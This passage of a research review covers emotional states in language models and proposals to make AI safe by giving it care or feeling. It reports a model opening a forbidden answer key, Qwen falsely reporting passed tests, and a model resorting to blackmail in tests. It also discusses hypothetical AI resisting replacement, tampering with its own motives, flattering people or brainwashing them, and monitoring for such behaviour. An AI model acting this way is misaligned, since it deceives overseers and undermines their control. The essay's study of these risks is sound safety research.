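Training can make a more lasting change than steering. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied models that seemed to become distressed when users kept rejecting their answers. When Gemma 3 27B's answers to an impossible puzzle were rejected seven times, more than 70 percent of conversations contained strong negative emotion, and some ended in incoherent pleas and rows of sad faces. The rate was below 1 percent for every model they tested outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's later training had made the problem worse, while equivalent training had reduced it in two other models.

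Soligo and colleagues paired 280 frustrated replies with calm replies to the same puzzles and trained Gemma to prefer the calm ones. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 to 0.3 percent across their tests, including on questions unlike the training puzzles, and mathematics and reasoning scores did not drop. Signs of negative emotion inside the model also decreased, so the training changed more than the tone of its replies. But it did not teach the model to recover from distress. When the researchers had it continue an already extremely distressed reply, 38 percent of the continuations were still highly frustrated.

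They measured what the model wrote, whereas Jhaveri and colleagues also measured whether it broke rules. Gemma's misconduct rate was 65 percent after seven rejections and 49 percent after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. Because the model was not steered, this result is better evidence about ordinary use than the steered blackmail rates. Activity along the frustration and desperation vectors predicted misconduct, but the frustration visible in the model's replies did not.

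Jhaveri and colleagues then trained several versions of the model and had each continue the same conversations, all of which contained seven rejections. They also tested whether each version could repair a wrong step in a piece of mathematical reasoning:

| Training | Change in misconduct | Change in wrong steps repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Calmly narrated solutions, with practice at finding errors | −18.5 points | +3.3 to +5.5 points |
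| Neutrally narrated solutions, with the same practice | −16.3 points | About the same |
| Calmly narrated solutions, without practice | −11.7 points | −2.0 to −3.2 points |
| A joyful character | −29.2 points | −5.2 points |
| Documents that present failure in a better light | −39.1 points | −22.7 points |

The two methods that reduced misconduct most also did the most damage to error correction. The joyful model caught 24.5 percent of planted errors, compared with 40.5 percent for the original. Qwen's false reports of passed tests under strong steering suggest that the state that pushes a model toward cheating overlaps with its recognition that something has gone wrong, so suppressing that state may also remove the recognition. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore recommend keeping such states within a safe range instead of making models as cheerful as possible.

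Neutral narration with error practice reduced misconduct almost as much as calm narration did, so a calm tone was not essential either. In the first three rows of the table, most of the improvement also appeared after conversations without rejections, so the training seems to have improved the model's behavior in general. Only the last two methods clearly reduced the extra misconduct that rejection causes.

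Anthropic suggests three other uses for its findings. Developers could monitor emotion vectors for early signs of trouble, avoid training models to hide emotional reactions, and include more examples of people handling pressure well in training text. The results from Gemma support monitoring, since the vectors predicted misconduct when the text did not. The results from Qwen show that it would be hard to choose a threshold for an alarm, because 73 percent of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level of task badness at which Qwen cheated in other runs. The rise in task badness within a run was more useful. Given one run with cheating and one without, it would correctly identify the run with cheating about 77 percent of the time.

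A simple rule could use the same pattern. A program running a coding agent can count failed tests and, after the fifth, tell the agent to stop and report what is wrong. Neither Jhaveri nor Fischl-Lanzoni and their colleagues compared their methods with such a rule. An emotion vector would be worth the extra effort if it warned of trouble that no counter could detect, such as a user gradually overcoming the model's resistance.

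## Proposals to make AI safe by giving it care or feeling

Researchers use steering and training for calmness to keep today's language models from misbehaving under pressure. Some prominent scientists also want to build AI that cares about people, so that it would treat them well even after becoming far more capable than they are.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks, made the best-known proposal at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He wanted technology companies to give AI "maternal instincts" to counter its drive for more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton expects a superintelligent system to want to survive and gain control, and he thinks trying to keep such machines permanently subservient won't work, according to The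 Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. The only example he could cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, and he compared humans to the babies and AI to the mothers (Fortune, 2025).

The example of a mother and her baby is better evidence for care than for control. A mother has almost unlimited power over a newborn, who can't punish neglect or reward kindness, and most mothers still look after their babies. But although a baby can get its mother out of bed at night, it can't decide where the family lives. Even if a maternal instinct worked perfectly in an AI, people would be safe without being in charge. Hinton seems to accept this. In September 2026, he said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people because that is the way to get things done (Ma,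 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

Hinton has given an aim and an example but has not described a mechanism. Developers would need a system that recognizes people and their needs, has a motive to meet those needs that outweighs its other goals, and keeps that motive as it changes. Small programs, such as Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents, already have the first two features in a very simple form. The empathic agent that Albarracin and colleagues studied kept cooperating with a partner that exploited it. That was a weakness in a game between equals, but Hinton's plan depends on something like it, since people may have little to offer a superintelligence in return. Conditional guilt, which survived among defectors in the evolutionary models, would protect only people who cooperated with the AI. However, a malicious person could also exploit unconditional care.

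The last requirement, a lasting motive, worries Hinton himself. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, citing the news agency EFE, reports that he questioned whether a protective disposition could last in a system able to modify its own code. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) covers his October 2026 talk at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, which contrasted AI as a tiger cub that grows up and devours its owners with AI as a mother with a helpless baby. He told *The Telegraph* that if developers don't make AI care about people, "we're toast". He also wants independent evaluators to test models, and Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

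At a summit in New York in 2026, Hinton repeated his call to give AI maternal instincts, which set off a dispute with cognitive scientists. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) describes the dispute as being about whether AI is a new kind of entity or a tool for prediction. Hinton believes that AI is already conscious, a claim that much of the scientific community rejects, according to Fabbretti's *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA* (2026).

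His safety proposal doesn't depend on that claim. A language model trained to predict text resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests, so a prediction tool can behave dangerously. Agents with only a few internal numbers have learned to help a partner. But the critics' view affects how a developer could check for care. If a model only predicts what a caring character would write, its kind words are weak evidence of what it will do when it plays a different character.

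### Machines with something to lose

Antonio Damasio, whose work on brain damage inspired many builders of emotional agents, started from the machine's own needs. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Kingson Man ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. They argue that in an unpredictable world it should have an overriding goal of its own, self-preservation, as living things do. *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), a blog post about the paper, quotes their complaint that today's robots do not represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it. A feeling machine would need three things:

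1. **A vulnerable body.** Soft materials can suffer damage and also sense it. Man and Damasio cite work on electronic skins that locate damage and on materials that repair themselves.
2. **A combined picture of its condition.** The machine would have to bring together signals from different senses.
3. **A process like homeostasis.** The machine would keep its condition within safe bounds and judge what it does by the effect on them.

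Man and Damasio predict that such machines would have equivalents of feeling and work better across a range of environments. They cite biology and progress in soft robotics as support, but do not report a test of a complete machine. The closest earlier case, Gadanho's robot, had homeostatic variables but no soft body. It managed to feed itself, which offers some support for the prediction about performance. However, self-preservation does not give a machine a reason to care about anyone else.

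Man and Damasio also co-wrote a 2023 article in *Science Robotics* that addressed this gap. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognizing emotions and reacting suitably. Without affect, they write, such systems promote sociopathic behavior, so preventing harm requires AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic. Their evidence is an analogy with people. According to USC Dornsife, part of the university where Damasio works, human sociopaths feel little concern for others' pain but at least fear consequences for themselves, whereas AI has no pain or fear of death to restrain it.

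Man's later coupled-homeostasis experiments with Yoshida support the claim that recognizing distress is not enough to make an agent help, but they don't show that the helper has to be vulnerable. The designers could have built an agent with no needs of its own and rewarded it for feeding its partner. That agent would never have had to choose between feeding its partner and feeding itself.

Vulnerability may still help a machine understand others. Practice on their own emotion displays helped Yoshida and Man's agents do this, but those agents worked alike. A robot with an electronic skin and a battery has little in common with a person, so its own states may be a poor guide to what a person feels.

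### The danger of a survival drive

Man and Damasio would deliberately build in self-protection, a drive that Hinton counts among the main dangers of superintelligence. Stephen Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), which they cite, offers a possible reply. It argues that a system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, because it can't reach the goal once someone switches it off. If self-protection arises anyway, giving the system a vulnerable body might add little risk. The blackmail test fits this argument, since the model had no body to protect.

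But protecting oneself for the sake of a task is different from valuing survival. Suppose an assistant cares only about finished work. It would finish 10 units if it kept running, and a newer system would finish 12, so it has no reason to resist replacement. If it also puts a value of 20 on its own survival, staying in service is worth 30 to it and replacement only 12. It now has a reason to resist even though the work would suffer. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

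Fear of consequences is also an unreliable restraint. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that a ruthless system afraid of getting caught will wait until it has a very good plan. Fear works best while people can still punish the system, and Hinton worries about superintelligence because people may lose that ability.

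### Reverse-engineering human social instincts

Byrnes has the most detailed plan for what to build. His plan is for a hypothetical "brain-like" AI rather than a language model. This AI would learn continually by reinforcement learning, much as he believes the human brain does, and he assumes it would by default pursue its reward with callous indifference to people. *My AGI safety research* (2025) distinguishes two ways to prevent this. Developers could try to shape particular desires, such as a wish to obey the law, or they could change the reward function from which all the AI's desires develop.

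He has concentrated on the reward function, because people have one too, and it sometimes leads to compassion and honesty. An earlier essay in his *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* series proposes that human social instincts come from fairly simple circuits, roughly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The research program is to find out what those circuits respond to, what signals they produce, and how a lifetime of learning turns the signals into moral behavior. Byrnes has since sketched four of the rewards that he thinks they produce:

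| | How the other person feels in general | How the other person feels about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seen as a friend | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when the friend is happy | Approval Reward: it feels good when the friend thinks well of one |
| Someone seen as an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when the enemy suffers | Provocation Reward: it feels good to anger the enemy |

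A designer could leave out the bottom row by setting the AI to treat everyone as a friend. The AI could still stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victim. Without this setting, it could gloat, as the bully Luke does in FearNot!

To install the top row, developers would need three components. The first is a set of internal concepts for human emotions, labeled so that the reward function can find them. Byrnes leans toward letting the AI form these concepts by watching people, after which developers would locate them inside it. The second component makes the AI apply the concepts to people, perhaps using detectors for faces and speech. The third turns the results into reward. Videos of people could provide Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward requires live conversation because the person must have feelings about the AI itself.

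Byrnes supports the plan with his theory of how these instincts work in the brain and with everyday human behavior, but he has not tested it on a machine. He would most like to have such an AI work out the risks of superintelligence and explain them frankly to people. He writes that he expects even this plan to fail but likes the alternatives less. In the closest earlier case, Hughes and colleagues added a guilt term to the reward of learning agents, which then began to clean up shared water. That term compared numbers of apples, which a program can count, whereas Sympathy Reward would depend on judging what a person feels.

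### LeCun's built-in objectives

In 2025, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now at New York University, said Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version" of LeCun's own plan, objective-driven AI (TechSpot, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*). Such a system could act only to complete objectives that people give it, subject to built-in guardrails. LeCun considers submission to humans and empathy the two most important guardrails. He would add many simple ones, such as not running people over, and he compares them all to instincts in animals.

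For example, if its owner asked for coffee, a household robot with such a design would predict the results of several routes to the kitchen. The fastest route could take 20 seconds but knock over a toddler. A guardrail would exclude it, and the robot would choose the best remaining route, which might take 35 seconds. The robot would not need to feel anything about the toddler, as long as it predicted the collision and nothing in its task could override the guardrail.

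LeCun's guardrails resemble the ethical governor in Arkin's military robot and would likewise block only harm that the system foresees. Some would also be much harder to build than others. A programmer can write a test for a collision, but an empathy guardrail would need an estimate of how each plan would affect everyone involved and a decision about how much harm is too much.

LeCun's comment also obscures a disagreement with Hinton, who has given up on making AI submissive. Futurism reports that LeCun earlier argued people shouldn't feel threatened by leading smarter machines, since political and business leaders already manage staff smarter than themselves. He wrote that evolution gave humans drives for dominance and submission, and that developers can simply build submission into AI assistants. But a leader's authority over clever staff also rests on laws, salaries and the power to dismiss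 them. These might not restrain a superintelligence, so control would depend almost entirely on the built-in drive. Submission can also conflict with empathy. If an owner tells a robot to frighten a child, its designer must already have decided which guardrail takes priority.

### What counts as care

All these proposals need an account of care that a machine can use, and nobody has one. Byrnes writes that a complete working model of human emotions would help, but that none exists and he doesn't know how to get one soon. He also doesn't know how to give a brain-like AI a complicated idea as its direct goal, such as what people would want if they knew more.

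Language models offer a partial answer, because they learn concepts of emotion without anyone defining them. Researchers have found emotion vectors in Claude, which is roughly the first component of Byrnes's plan. But the same vectors represent the feelings of fictional characters. An AI rewarded whenever its concept of a happy person became active could earn that reward by writing stories with happy endings. The reward would have to depend on a real person's happiness, which requires a reliable way to tell real people from fictional ones.

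A related problem is whom the AI would care about. Byrnes writes that the AI could be as indifferent to some people as most humans are to bacteria, or it could spend resources on the "welfare" of teddy bears. Maternal care is an awkward model because mothers usually favor their own children. An AI with a mother's devotion to its developer or its home country might treat everyone else badly. Byrnes suggests using video classifiers to choose whose approval the AI wants. This could exclude bad influences, but it would also let whoever configures the classifiers make the AI seek their own approval.

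Even care for the right people could be overbearing. Byrnes expects that an AI driven only by Sympathy Reward would try to maximize pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables and drugging them. Approval Reward is supposed to counteract this. Suppose an AI rates three plans for a person by the pleasure they would bring and by what the person would think of the AI afterwards (the numbers are illustrative):

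| Plan | Pleasure | Approval | Score with sympathy alone | Score with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the person live as they choose | 6 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Drug the person against their will | 10 | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| Change the person's mind, then drug them | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

An AI that wants approval would reject the second plan but prefer the third to any other. Byrnes recognizes that an AI seeking immediate approval will flatter people, and that one seeking their eventual approval may brainwash them.

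Byrnes answers that Approval Reward also gives people a different kind of motive. Someone may want to be the sort of person a fictional hero would admire, and a fictional hero can't be brainwashed. An AI that took pride in being honest in this way would reject the third plan. Byrnes thinks such pride can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the designers set up the AI's motives correctly. One obstacle is that an AI can probably learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people react to how it comes across. He hopes to get around this by giving the AI an innate dislike of confusion, which could develop into real pride in truth and clarity.

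The two rewards also have to be balanced. Byrnes infers that some intermediate level of sympathy should work, since very strong sympathy would override every other motive and very weak sympathy would have no effect, but he doesn't know what that level is. A level that works in one situation may fail in another, as it did for Sanyal's planning agent when helping took more energy.

### Changing or gaming the signal

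Hinton's doubt about self-modification is easiest to examine in a simple agent. In the coupled-homeostasis experiments, an agent's total need included half of its partner's need, so feeding a hungry partner reduced the total by about 1.5. The agents could not change the weight given to the partner's need. If an agent could have set that weight to zero, its total need would have immediately fallen by the same 1.5 without feeding the partner, and it could still have eaten the food itself.

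This change would be very attractive to an agent that wants its future total to be low, but it would achieve nothing for an agent that judges the future by its current formula, because that formula still includes the partner's hunger, which will probably continue. The second kind of agent would want to protect its concern for others, much as a loving parent would refuse a pill that ended the love. Byrnes seems to rely on a similar argument when he says in a footnote that his plans should be stable under self-modification if they work at all, though he adds that he didn't think about it too carefully.

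This is a reasonable answer to deliberate tampering if developers can build the second kind of agent. People are only partly of that kind. Byrnes notes that they choose whether to empathize or shut someone out partly based on which feels better. EMA copies this tendency, since it can relieve distress by devaluing a goal or avoiding information. An AI that felt real distress at human suffering could learn to ignore the suffering.

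The answer also doesn't cover changes the AI never intended. Byrnes describes a dilemma for developers who use labeled examples to train an AI's immediate reactions to good and bad. If they keep training it, new technology will eventually stop the labels from matching what they were meant to measure, as when a drug makes miserable people smile. If they stop, the AI's old reactions may no longer make sense as its understanding changes. For example, an AI that learned what a person is before anyone could copy a mind into a computer may not know how to treat the copies. Byrnes leans toward continued training and hopes the AI will use its foresight to protect what it values.

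Researchers could study part of this problem now by giving a coupled agent an action that lowers the weight it puts on its partner's need. If the agent learned to use the action whenever the partner was hungry, its care would not be a reliable safeguard, because the agent would reduce it when the partner needed help.

### The human example and the limits of rules

Byrnes's main reply to the pessimists is that humans show the approach can work. If people are capable of bringing about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI should be too, and if they aren't, there is little hope either way. This argument shows at most that success is possible. Human instincts develop in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, as he acknowledges, and an AI would share none of these. People also turn out very differently from one another, so Byrnes wants to study how innate differences lead to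 different adult personalities. Designers would then know which settings to copy.

Most people also have less power than a superintelligence would, and live among others who can catch and shame them. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out, which a superintelligence might have no reason to do. On reflection, he finds that he dislikes lying even when nobody would mind, but doesn't mind annoying people with an honest disagreement, so pride seems to matter more to him than fear. This is one person's introspection, however, and his other example is also weak evidence. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore stayed fairly humble through 30 years in power, but Byrnes acknowledges that Lee's power was never absolute. Hinton's example of mothers is better, since parents care for infants who could never catch or punish them. The comparison is still limited, because infants soon grow up and parents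 can't rewrite their instinct to care for them.

Supporters of care can also point out that rules and instructions fail on their own. Hinton gives the example of an AI that is told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and might decide that the best way is to get rid of people. A smarter AI would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, but understanding this doesn't make the AI care about it. Hinton adds that today's systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they are given. In the simulation by Batzorig and colleagues, rules also did little to reduce near-collisions until the designers added one about the distance between agents.

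A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed an alternative that needs neither feeling nor a long list of rules, citing *Risk-Averse AIs* by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Developers would train AI to strongly prefer a small certain reward to a gamble on a large one. The AI would then accept payment for its work rather than risk trying to take over, whatever else it valued.

Byrnes responded with the example of an AI that advises people on how to stop someone else's dangerous system. Honest advice may be unwelcome and earn the AI nothing, while pleasing but useless advice is certain to earn it 500 dollars. The preference for a sure reward that keeps the AI from rebelling also gives it a reason to tell people what they want to hear.
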